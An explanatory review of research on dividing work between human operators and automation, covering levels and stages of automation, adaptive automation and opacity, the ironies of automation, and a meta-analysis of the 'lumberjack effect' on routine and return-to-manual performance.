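# Trade-offs in dividing work between people and automation, and the opacity of adaptive automation

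## What it means to divide work between people and machines

In function allocation, the designers of a system decide which jobs people will do and which machines will do. It belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and much of the research comes from aviation, industrial process control and the military. A function is something that must happen for the system to reach its goal, such as holding an aircraft at its assigned height or keeping a reactor core cool. The operator is the person who works with the automated system and may have to supervise it or take over from it.

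Deciding which tasks to automate is difficult because a machine that takes over one task usually changes the rest of the person's job. A pilot who hands the flying to an autopilot has more attention to spare, but may follow the flight less closely and get less practice at flying by hand. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to ease this conflict with adaptive automation, which changes the division of work while the work is going on. These changes can make the operator lose track of what the machine is doing, or why.

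Designers have traditionally divided work between people and machines in one of three ways, according to a classification by the engineer William Rouse that Inagaki (2003) uses in *Adaptive Automation*. The first is to compare people with machines on each function and give the function to whichever does it better. The second is to automate everything that technology allows and leave the rest to the operator. The third is to hire a person wherever a person is cheaper than a machine. Inagaki objected that the second and third methods ignore human characteristics and may leave operators unsure whether a given function is theirs or the machine's.

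### The Fitts list

The best-known comparison of people with machines comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report on American air traffic control. The ten psychologists, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor, were planning a long programme of research and needed some idea of what people would do in the control system of the future. They could imagine anything from a system with no human operators to one in which people still made most of the critical decisions, helped by better displays and computers. To narrow this down, they listed what people and machines each did better.

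| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
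| Inductive reasoning, from many cases to a general principle | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Some entries rested on measurements. The human eye, for example, can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. In the machines' favour, the team cited an experiment in which blindfolded, disoriented pilots in an aircraft had to level the wings once they could see the instrument panel. They took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls, and an autopilot would have responded much sooner. The team admitted that other entries were closer to informed opinion. On judgment, they argued that an experienced controller can handle a new kind of emergency by drawing on earlier ones that were partly similar, and that nobody had yet built a machine to do this.

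Fitts and colleagues compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that they could not foresee what engineers might build later. Machines have since caught up with people in much of what the list counted as human strengths. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a literature review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, notes that machines now rival or exceed people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human. Critics have also said that the list is too general, and contains too few numbers, to settle an actual design.

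In the same chapter of the 1951 report, Fitts and colleagues warned that if machines did the controlling and people only watched, the people would have long stretches with little to do and would grow bored and inattentive or even fall asleep. Yet anyone who takes over in an emergency has to know the traffic situation at that moment and for a short time before it. They therefore proposed that machines should generally monitor people, for example with equipment that would stop a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They thought the evidence for this was good, but still listed the claim that people are poor monitors among the hypotheses for researchers to test.

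### Levels, stages and degree of automation

A list of this kind gives each function to one side or the other. That was a poor fit for the machines that interested Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, who reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. An operator at the surface might steer an arm by hand until it gripped a nut, leave the computer to unscrew the nut, and then take the arm back. Sheridan and Verplank described such mixtures with a scale of levels of automation. Inagaki gives a later, simplified version with ten levels, which run roughly as follows:

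1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer presents all the possible actions.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommended action if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. It acts without asking and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
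9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears about it.
10. It chooses and acts entirely without the person.

Some of the steps are larger than they look. If the operator is busy and doesn't answer, the action doesn't happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The computer does the same share of the work at levels 7 through 9, which differ only in how much the operator finds out. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed the scale to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics later complained that the scale didn't help designers choose a level, which its inventors had never intended it to do.

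The scale describes how independently a machine works on a task, but not which part of the task it works on. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added this as a separate dimension in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They distinguished four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In a hospital, for example, a monitor detects an abnormal symptom and sounds an alert (gathering information). Software combines this symptom with others to make a diagnosis (analysis) and recommends a treatment (choosing an action). An infusion pump then delivers the drug (carrying it out).

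Each stage can have its own level of automation. A hospital could leave the diagnosis entirely to software and the choice of treatment entirely to a physician, or do the reverse. Within the treatment stage, the software might list every suitable drug, recommend one, order it once the physician agrees, or order it unless the physician cancels within a minute.

Researchers combine the stage and level of automation into a degree of automation. Suppose two hospitals use the same alerts and diagnostic software, but the first has treatment software that lists several options and the second has treatment software that recommends only one. The second hospital has a higher degree of automation because the level is higher at the same stage. If the second hospital also uses a pump to deliver the drug, while a nurse injects it at the first, the degree rises again because automation now reaches a later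 stage.

This ranks systems but doesn't measure the distance between them, so it can't show that the step from diagnosis to recommended treatment is as large as the step from recommendation to pump. Some pairs of systems can't be ranked at all. One hospital might have fully automatic diagnosis and no automated help with treatment, while another has modest help with both. The first is more automated at the earlier stage and the second at the later one, and there is no common unit for combining these differences. Experimenters who want to study the effects of "more automation" therefore have to compare systems in which one is at least as automated as the other at every stage.

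### What the division does to the operator

Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. One reason is that a machine can take over a task while a person remains responsible for the outcome. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, distinguish the assignment of a task (who performs it) from responsibility for its outcome and from authority (the power to change how the task proceeds or who performs it). When a pump takes over an infusion, the pump has the assignment, but the nurse may still be responsible for the patient's getting the right dose. The nurse therefore has to check the pump, a job that did not exist when nurses gave the drug by hand. Feigh and colleagues call such extra duties "induced" functions, which include monitoring, communicating and coordinating.

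Researchers judge a division of work first by routine performance, which is how well the person and the machine together do the job when everything is working. They also measure workload, situation awareness and return-to-manual performance.

Workload is how much of a person's mental capacity the work takes up. A pump that holds the dose steady should lower workload, unless setting up and checking the pump takes as much attention as the pump saves.

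Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The nurse, for example, would know the current dose, understand why this patient needs it, and anticipate how the patient's blood pressure will respond if the dose continues. Some experimenters test this directly by questioning operators about the situation. Others infer it from mistakes, such as failing to notice that the automation has left something out.

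Return-to-manual performance is how well the operator does a task after the automation that was doing it has failed. If the pump stops, the nurse has to work out the dose and give it correctly, perhaps after months of leaving this to the machine. Routine performance doesn't measure whether the nurse can do this, since it covers only the time when the pump was working.

### Fixed and changing allocations

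In static allocation, designers divide the work once, before anyone uses the system. Inagaki shows that this would suit an airliner badly. Either the pilots or the automation can handle the flight's sideways path (lateral navigation) and its climb and descent (vertical navigation). Pilots usually do both during take-off, often hand both to the automation while cruising, and may take one back for the descent. A static design would have to give each function to the same party for the whole flight, and none of the four possible combinations is practical.

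In adaptable automation, the machine's role changes during the work only when the operator decides, as when an airline pilot switches the autopilot on or off. In adaptive automation, the system itself changes who does what, or how it behaves, during the work. It does so when a condition called a trigger is met, such as a high estimate of the operator's workload. A handoff is the moment when a task passes from person to machine, or back.

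The idea of adaptive automation came from an Air Force-funded project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit, which began at the University of Illinois in 1974. The researchers found cases in which the pilot's and the computer's courses of action were each reasonable but conflicted. They tried to divide the roles using a Fitts-style comparison of human and machine abilities but, as Rouse later recalled, grew frustrated with it. In many situations either the person or the computer could do a task acceptably, so they questioned why it should belong to only one of them.

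An adaptive system has criteria for reallocating tasks so as to protect safety, performance or the operator's workload, so a change of allocation during the work does not by itself make a system adaptive. In an example of Inagaki's, pilots have prepared an automatic landing when a strong south wind forces them to use the same runway from the other end, which has no equipment for automatic landings. They disengage the autopilot and fly the approach by hand, over mountains and short of time. The flying has passed from machine to person, at a moment that makes the pilots' work harder. Feigh and colleagues do not make this distinction and use "dynamic" and "adaptive" function allocation interchangeably. They also count as adaptive some changes that move no task, such as a car's map display showing more detail in slow city traffic than on a fast desert road.

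Opacity is the operator's inability to tell that the system has changed, why it changed, or what it will do next. For example, a nurse may find that an adaptive pump is delivering less of a drug than an hour ago, but be unable to tell whether the pump responded to the patient's blood pressure or a colleague changed the setting. Transparency is the degree to which a system shows its state, the reasons for its actions, and what it will do next. The pump would be more transparent if its display showed the new dose, the blood pressure reading that prompted it, and the time of the next adjustment.

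### How designers allocate functions now

In October 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a rule for advanced reactors that would require applicants to document how they had allocated the plant's safety functions. The agency's main technical basis for judging such documents dates from 1983, so Dickerson and colleagues reviewed the research on allocation methods published since then, screening 8,729 sources and keeping 123.

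About 39 per cent of these used qualitative methods, in which designers describe the possible divisions in words and choose among them using expert judgment or operating experience. About 24 per cent used quantitative methods and 27 per cent used a mix. In one quantitative method for assembly work, a robot takes on more of the tasks when its human partner slows down or makes too many errors, and gives them back when the person recovers. Across forty years of papers, the reviewers found no meaningful relation between a paper's date and the kind of method it used.

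The older ideas are still in use. Of the 123 sources, 112 discussed levels of automation, and most of the qualitative schemes descended from the 1978 scale or the four-stage model. Few sources cited the Fitts list, but nearly all the papers on keeping people involved reflected its reasoning in recommending that the human retain authority over decisions. New reactor designs are harder to describe as a division between people and automation alone. When a tube bursts in a steam generator, the reactor should shut itself down, with the operator as backup. The operator then follows a procedure to isolate the damaged generator, while natural circulation of water cools the core without action by a person or control system. Dickerson and colleagues argue that designers should allocate functions across people, automation and physical processes together.

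The papers Dickerson and colleagues reviewed overwhelmingly favoured moderate automation, around levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, where the operator can still approve or stop an action. The review counted researchers' recommendations but did not pool measurements of how operators performed at each level, and it left out research on driving. Many of the papers also warned designers against automating a task merely because a machine could do it.

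## Why dividing work creates trade-offs, and whether they can be avoided

*MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) argued that automation transforms how people work and makes them adapt their skills and routines. Planning automation by listing a job's tasks and handing some to the machine leaves these changes out, because it assumes that the operator will simply have less to do and will do the rest at least as well as before. The paper therefore argued against planning automation this way. "MABA-MABA", short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for the Fitts list.

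### How the remaining work changes

Two decades earlier, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had described such changes in industrial plants that run automatically until something goes wrong and an operator has to take over. Bainbridge pointed out that designers who automate everything they can may leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them. She also argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder.

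Dividing work creates trade-offs partly because doing the easy parts keeps the operator informed. Someone who controls a plant by hand keeps an up-to-date mental picture of it, made up more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has been leaving the adjustments to a computer has no such picture when an alarm sounds, and may have to act before forming one.

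The automation can also hide the fault. Suppose a tank has a slowly growing leak, and a controller keeps opening the inlet valve a little further to compensate. The level stays normal until the valve is fully open, then drops. An operator adjusting the valve by hand would probably have noticed much earlier that they had to keep opening it further.

Some tasks that look separate on a list are physically connected. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, give the example of a pilot who flies with the control column while an autothrottle manages the engines. When the autothrottle changes the aircraft's speed, the nose tends to rise or fall, and the pilot, who no longer controls the throttle, has to correct it.

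Feigh and Pritchett also observe that automation usually lowers average workload but can raise peak workload. If an air traffic controller changes the route of a highly automated airliner, the crew may suddenly have to reprogram the flight computer, answer the controller and find new charts. Their average workload over the flight is still lower than it would be without the automation, but they have too little to do for hours and too much to do for a few minutes.

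### Monitoring and coordination

The monitoring that automation adds to the operator's job is hard to do well, as Fitts and colleagues suspected in 1951. Bainbridge concluded from psychologists' experiments on vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

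Even an attentive operator may be unable to tell whether the computer is right. It can weigh more variables than a person and do it faster, so nobody can follow its decisions step by step as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if engineers installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough for the job, the operator is poorly equipped to do even that. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She concluded that where people must check the details, the computer has to use methods and speeds they can follow, even if other methods would work better. The designers then give up some routine performance so that the operator can supervise.

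The added work of checking a computer's answers can also outweigh the benefit of its help. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer's answers as well.

Feigh and Pritchett distinguish taskwork, which achieves the goal, from the teamwork that coordinates it. Each way of dividing the same taskwork creates its own teamwork. On a modern flight deck, for instance, the automation can manage the whole flight path except for the target altitude, which the pilot must enter each time air traffic control issues a new one. This step exists only because of how the designers divided the job, and the automation depends on the pilot to do it promptly. Communication from automation to people also causes trouble, because automation has traditionally had no way to sense,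 as human colleagues usually can, when someone is too busy to be interrupted.

### Acting and answering for the result

Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, described what can go wrong when a person stays responsible for a machine's work. The example was an imaginary computer consultant, modeled on the programs companies were then building to reproduce experts' judgment. The user supplies the data the program requests, and the program returns a solution. The user is responsible for what happens next and can, in principle, overrule the program.

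Woods doubted that users had this authority in practice, because they could only accept or reject what the program offered. A user who expects heavy blame for wrongly overruling the computer may never overrule it, while another may find grounds to reject everything. Woods called this the responsibility/authority double bind. In both cases, either the user or the program contributes almost nothing to the decision. Referring a problem to a human specialist usually avoids this, because the specialist both makes the decision and answers for it.

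Users could protect themselves by solving the problem independently and comparing answers, but this takes the time the program was supposed to save. Stepping in halfway is also hard. Woods quoted a 1984 complaint about circuit design, in which a program lays out the wiring but leaves five wires unconnected for the engineer. The engineer doesn't know why the program put everything else where it did, and has to rethink the whole problem.

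Woods presented the double bind as a danger, citing reports of it from existing decision aids and automated plants, but did not claim that it always occurs. He noted that researchers knew very little about how well people can tell a machine's good solutions from its bad ones. This ability matters because the bind is worst when checking an answer is as hard as finding it, and many answers are easier to check than to find. A pilot can see on a map that a proposed route avoids a storm without being able to work out which route burns the least fuel. When a check is this easy, it is reasonable to hold the pilot responsible for avoiding the storm even though a computer chose the route.

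Woods proposed building programs that supply evidence and help the user decide. This keeps authority and responsibility together, but the user has to do more of the thinking. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a later paper on pilots' control tasks, similarly warns only that turning controllers into monitors is potentially problematic, especially when society still holds the monitor responsible for the outcome.

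### Lost practice

Bainbridge explained that when skilled plant operators spend years monitoring a process, their sense of how much to adjust it, and when, deteriorates from lack of use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level quickly and smoothly with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. After years of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner.

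When such an operator takes over, something is probably wrong with the process, so it needs unusual actions. If the process starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is the fault or a clumsy correction. Bainbridge argued that the person taking over needs more skill and a lighter load than average, and is likely to have neither.

Automation erodes knowledge as well as manual skill. People learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned by controlling older plants manually, and that later generations would never get that chance. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers on people and automation in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* and extended the concern to office work. Staff who rely on software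 that works well can lose their knowledge of the process it handles, and then struggle when it fails. Vu and colleagues note that most of the research is about physical control tasks, often in emergencies, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to offices.

Designers can keep operators in practice if they accept the extra time and expense. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on simulators. However, no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. The better the automation, the less practice operators get in normal work, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed something similar for work that people delegate to AI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*. The system would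 accept some inefficiency by sometimes giving people tasks it could do itself, so that they stay able to intervene.

### Measuring several effects at once

If one division of work affects the operator in so many ways, a designer who looks only at workload will miss most of them. Feigh and Pritchett set out five requirements for a sound division:

1. Each person or machine can perform every function it has, taken singly.
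2. Each can also perform its whole set of functions together, under realistic conditions.
3. The coordination that the division creates is reasonable.
4. The division suits the way the work unfolds over time, including unexpected events.
5. The designers chose the division deliberately, preferably before building the technology.

The Fitts list, which compares people and machines, deals mainly with requirement 1. A division of work could meet that requirement and still leave the pilot with tasks that are each manageable but all due in the same minute.

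In a companion paper, *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), Pritchett, Kim and Feigh turned such concerns into measures covering eight issues. They warned that the measures might conflict and said that designers should examine them together. The last column of the table gives an example of how each kind of improvement could make something else worse.

| Issue | What it concerns | What an improvement might cost |
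|---|---|---|
| Workload | How much the person has to do, and when | Less work by hand can mean more monitoring |
| Stability of the work environment | Whether the person can foresee what the work will demand | A fixed routine leaves less room to respond to events |
| Mismatch of responsibility and authority | Whether the person answers for functions that the machine performs | Returning those functions to the person adds work |
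| Incoherence | Whether each party's functions fit together sensibly | Keeping related functions together can overload one party |
| Interruptions | How often the automation breaks into the person's work | Fewer messages can leave the person less informed |
| Boundary conditions | Whether the automation has to work outside the conditions it can handle | Returning control earlier means more takeovers |
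| Limits on human adaptation | Whether people can choose a method that suits the situation | More freedom can mean less consistency between crews |
| Mission performance | How well the whole system achieves its purpose | The most efficient flight path may be hard for pilots to check |

An airliner's descent shows how resolving one conflict can create another. Suppose the automation controls both speed and height. The pilots have little to do by hand, but they are responsible for the whole flight path and have to monitor it. If the designers return control of height to the pilots, the mismatch between what the pilots control and what they are responsible for shrinks, but their workload grows. Because speed and height affect each other, the pilots and the automation may now interfere with each other. Returning control of speed as well solves this problem but increases the pilots' workload again.

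Pritchett, Kim and Feigh demonstrated the measures on computer simulations of an aircraft's descent. Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, the final report of the project for NASA that produced this work, describes the experiment. The team compared four divisions of work, from highly automated to mostly manual, in four scenarios: a normal arrival, a late instruction to descend, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind. They also varied how thoroughly the simulated pilot monitored the flight and how many tasks the pilot could handle at once, which made 144 combinations. They counted separately the monitoring that arose only because the pilot was responsible for something the automation was doing. The simulation could count the actions each division required, but because the pilots were software, it could not show how demanding a real crew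 would find them.

The eight measures cannot be added into a single score, because they have no common unit and some of them reflect different causes of the same problem. A division of work that improves five measures and worsens three is therefore not necessarily better. Somebody has to judge how much extra monitoring to accept for a given saving in fuel. According to *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues similarly concluded that allocating functions is fundamentally a matter of exploring trade-offs among the options, and that a good allocation method should identify those trade-offs.

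### Competence, workload and unpredictability

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argued more generally that reducing a person's workload makes the machine less predictable to them if the system's competence (how well the person and the machine together handle the situations they meet) stays the same. Handling varied situations well requires decisions, and leaving more of them to the machine saves the person work but makes it harder for them to predict what the machine will do.

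*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) gives the example of a traveller who asks a subordinate to arrange a trip. The traveller can just say "Get me to LAX on Monday" (LAX is the main airport in Los Angeles), or can also specify the booking website, a non-stop flight if possible, a car and a hotel. The short instruction saves the traveller effort because it leaves more decisions to the subordinate.

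Suppose the trip involves five yes-or-no choices: whether to fly non-stop, leave in the morning, buy a refundable ticket, stay near the airport and rent a car. A traveller who makes all five knows what kind of trip to expect. If the traveller delegates all five, 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 kinds of trip would satisfy the instruction. Each choice the traveller keeps adds one decision and halves the number of possibilities, so keeping two leaves eight.

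The number 32 may overstate the traveller's uncertainty, because a regular assistant has habits. If the traveller can guess each choice correctly nine times out of ten, and the choices are independent, all five guesses will be right about 59 per cent of the time. But learning the assistant's habits takes several trips, so some of the effort has been made earlier rather than avoided. A traveller who is happy with any hotel loses nothing by not knowing which one it will be, and may still be quite certain of being in Los Angeles on Monday, which is the result that matters.

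A traveller who asks to approve the itinerary before the assistant buys it must look at all five choices to approve it knowingly, even though approval seems like a single decision. Checking the choices is usually quicker than making them, so the traveller still saves some work. Miller argues more generally that a supervisor can limit or review a subordinate's decisions but must hand over some authority to benefit from delegating. In *Delegation and transparency*, Miller (2014) applied this to automated systems, arguing that people who had to know everything the automation was doing, and why, would save no mental work.

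NASA made the opposite choice with its Mars rovers. It did not fully trust them to act independently, and had a sizeable team of engineers direct them in detail. This made the rovers more predictable but required a great deal of human work.

Shared assumptions can reduce both drawbacks to some extent. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) gives the example of a "Hail Mary" in American football, a last-chance play in which many players run far down the field and the quarterback throws to one of them. Two words are enough to call the play, although the players could carry it out in endless ways. Nobody has to tell them not to shoot their opponents, because everyone already accepts the rules of the game and of society. Machines share far fewer of these assumptions. Miller added that a supervisor may misjudge which assumptions a subordinate shares, and then even a short, clear instruction can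 have surprising results.

### How far the trade-offs are unavoidable

Some improvements don't require a trade-off. Bainbridge complained of control rooms where the many flashing red lights confused operators. Because that design was so poor, a display that showed operators where the trouble had started could lower their workload, improve their situation awareness and speed up their response all at once.

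The conflict becomes strict only when no improvements of this kind remain. A design is efficient if no available alternative is better on one measure without being worse on another. Any change that improves an efficient design on one measure therefore makes it worse on another. Because this is true by definition, designers can't use it to work out whether a particular cockpit or power station is efficient, or how much awareness its operators would lose for a given reduction in workload. It also doesn't prove that a conflict exists, since one available design might be the best on every measure. New technology also adds alternatives, so a design that was efficient ten years ago may not be efficient now.

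Miller and Parasuraman's argument has more content and is close to a logical truth, assuming that competence stays the same and that learning how the machine will choose takes effort. An assistant who always books the first flight of the day takes no effort to use and is perfectly predictable, but will handle some trips badly. The traveller avoids the conflict between workload and predictability by accepting less competence.

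Better engineering can relax the assumption about competence in the other direction. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) varied how predictable and how accurate a self-adjusting computer interface was. Users were much more satisfied when both improved, and greater accuracy also made them perform better and use the adaptive features more. A more accurate interface can therefore help users even if it is no easier to predict. But the experiment tested ordinary computer use, and unpredictability matters less to users who can easily recover from an interface's mistake than it does to a pilot.

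People tend to monitor automation poorly and lose skills they don't practice, but neither effect is logically necessary. Someone could conceivably watch an unchanging gauge all night or keep a skill for years without using it. Only measurement can therefore show how large these losses are and which kinds of automation cause them. Employers can offset some of these losses with training or additional staff, but both cost money, so whether this avoids the trade-off depends on whether money is one of the measures.

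Bainbridge's account of leftover tasks and Woods's account of the double bind are better understood as warnings to designers than as descriptions of unavoidable trade-offs. A designer can plan the operator's job as a whole, or make sure that whoever is responsible for a decision has the information and time to change it. Bainbridge wrote only that automation "may expand rather than eliminate" the problems with the human operator.

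A more drastic response is to remove the operator, which works for some functions. Bainbridge recommended that a plant shut itself down automatically where this is simple and cheap. She also argued that failures that develop within a few seconds without warning, as they can in a nuclear reactor, require a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded, nobody should build the plant. Automating the response to such a failure sacrifices no useful human ability, because a person could not act in time.

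An aircraft in flight is different because it has to keep flying while the pilot or the automation deals with a fault. Without a pilot, it has only the responses its designers gave it. Bainbridge counted designers' errors as a major source of operating problems, and these errors would remain, with no one on board to correct them. People would still have to maintain, adjust and improve the system, and they would need to understand equipment they never operate. Removing the pilot does eliminate one trade-off, because nobody needs to stay ready to take over. Whether it makes flying safer depends on how often the automation would meet a situation that only a pilot could handle, compared with how often a pilot would cause an accident that the automation would avoid.

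## How the costs and benefits have been measured

Experimenters study the trade-off between routine and return-to-manual performance by having people do the same task with more and less automation. The automation works properly for a while and then, in many of the experiments, fails without warning. If people with more automation do better before the failure and worse after it, the trade-off exists for that task.

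In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had thirty people work on a simulated control task that involved monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. The researchers varied which of these functions the person and the computer performed. People benefited most from having the computer carry out the chosen action, but only under normal conditions. They recovered less well from automation failures if the computer had been doing this for them. Having the computer select the option lowered their workload and improved their situation awareness, but hardly improved performance.

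Other experiments had different results: in some, more automation did no harm when it failed, while others suggested that an intermediate amount was best. Most were too small to settle the question alone, so in 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of separate studies) of 18 experiments.

### The lumberjack effect

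Onnasch and colleagues were testing for what they called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation should improve routine performance and lower workload, but also reduce situation awareness and worsen performance when the automation fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a later article by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, gives the example of software that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. Surgeons with highly automated software should be faster and more accurate while it works, but if it fails, their performance should suffer more than that of surgeons whose software did less for them.

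The team looked for experiments since 1990 that had compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original articles reported how large the effects were, so the team worked with rankings instead:

1. They ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation, with fully manual work at the bottom.
2. They ranked the same conditions by result, such as how quickly people found faults. Conditions shared a rank unless the difference between them was statistically significant.
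3. They calculated how well the two rankings agreed, using a correlation called Kendall's tau. It runs from −1, when the rankings are opposite, to +1, when they are the same.
4. They averaged the correlations across experiments and tested whether the average differed from zero.

For example, suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation. People find faults significantly faster with high automation than with low or medium, but low and medium don't differ significantly. In two of the three pairs of conditions, people are faster with more automation, and the third pair is a tie. The formula divides the agreements minus the disagreements (2 − 0) by the square root of 3 × 2, where 3 is the number of pairs that differ in automation and 2 is the number that differ in result. The correlation is 2/√6, or about +.82.

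| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | Results as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | Better in 12, no different in 3, worse in 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | Worse in 5, little or no different in 3, better in 1 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | Lower in 6, no different in 4, higher in 2 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | Lower in 5, no different in 4, higher in 2 |

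All four averages are in the direction the team predicted. For workload, a negative correlation is a benefit, because it means people with more automation felt less burdened. The team also looked at how well people did on a second task performed at the same time, which indicates how much attention they had to spare. The average for this was +.29, but five of the eight experiments found no relation.

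These averages measure how consistently the results went one way, not how large the effects were. An experiment with two conditions and a significant difference between them scores +1 or −1, however large the difference is. An experiment may also score zero because it had too few participants to detect an effect. The averages of +.51 and −.34 therefore don't establish that the benefit of automation is larger than its cost.

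A single ranking by overall amount of automation can also hide what happened within an experiment. Endsley and Kaber's experiment contributed a correlation of only +.03 for return-to-manual performance, although one of its main findings was that people recovered less well after the computer had been carrying out the actions. Recovery depended on which function the computer performed, and this did not correspond closely to the overall amount of automation.

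The statistical evidence is much stronger for the benefit than for the costs. The p-value is the probability of getting an average at least as far from zero as the one observed if automation really made no difference, and researchers usually require it to be below .05. It was .0005 for routine performance, .031 for return-to-manual performance and .049 for situation awareness. The team used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. This is defensible when a theory predicts the direction in advance, as it did here, but two-tailed tests would double these figures, leaving only the result for routine performance below .05.

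The workload result is weaker than the team reported. They gave a p-value of .056, but their test statistic (t = −1.284, from 12 experiments) corresponds to a one-tailed value of about .11. The experiments therefore do not establish whether people generally feel less burdened by a task when a machine does more of it. The extra work of monitoring the machine is one reason they might not.

### When the machine starts choosing the action

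Onnasch and colleagues next asked whether some increases in automation are riskier than others. They selected six experiments in which the less automated system only gathered or analysed information and the more automated one also helped to choose or carry out an action. In a hospital, for example, the first system might diagnose an illness, and the second might also recommend the treatment. The average correlation in these experiments was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, so both the benefit and the cost appeared more consistently.

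The team's explanation was that choosing an action oneself helps maintain situation awareness. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it, and something similar may happen with decisions. Choosing a treatment requires a physician to think about the patient's condition in a way that approving a recommendation does not.

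However, the −.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, which found return-to-manual correlations of −.82 and −1.00. Manzey, Onnasch and a colleague, Juliane Reichenbach, carried out both, in 2011 and 2012. The other four did not measure how people coped after a complete breakdown. The team also looked for this boundary, along with several other possible influences, after seeing the overall results, which makes a chance finding more likely. The idea is plausible, but two experiments by the same researchers can't establish that there is a general danger point.

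Onnasch and colleagues still drew practical advice from it. They recommended that designers keep operators at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions if it matters how well they take over after a failure. They rejected the simpler rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because they saw no degree below which the benefits came without drawbacks. Their advice is more specific than the general preference for moderate automation that Dickerson and colleagues found among researchers.

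The other factors the team examined, including participants' expertise, the number of simultaneous tasks and the type of display, made no clear difference. With so few experiments, though, the team could easily have missed a real effect. None of the 18 experiments trained people by letting them experience a failure beforehand, so the meta-analysis couldn't show whether such training helps.

### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

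The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation in nuclear control rooms, looked at the other four separately in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018). They doubted that findings from simple laboratory tasks applied to control rooms.

More automation improved routine performance in only one of the four experiments, which tested airline pilots. Routine performance got worse in another and was unrelated to automation in the other two. Three experiments measured situation awareness, and only one, with air traffic controllers, measured return-to-manual performance. Neither measure was related to automation. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the lumberjack effect might hold for simple work but saw little evidence for it in complex work.

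The four experiments they selected did not give much evidence against it either. One had six participants, all military personnel working outside their own specialty, and another had three participants for each kind of automation. The ranking method treats every non-significant difference as a tie, so experiments this small will often score zero even if automation has a real effect.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) analysed how licensed operators performed in a more direct test, using a simulator that reproduced the control room of a complete nuclear plant. Eight three-person crews each used four versions of a computerised procedure system, software that takes a crew through the steps of an operating procedure. The versions ranged from manual to highly automated.

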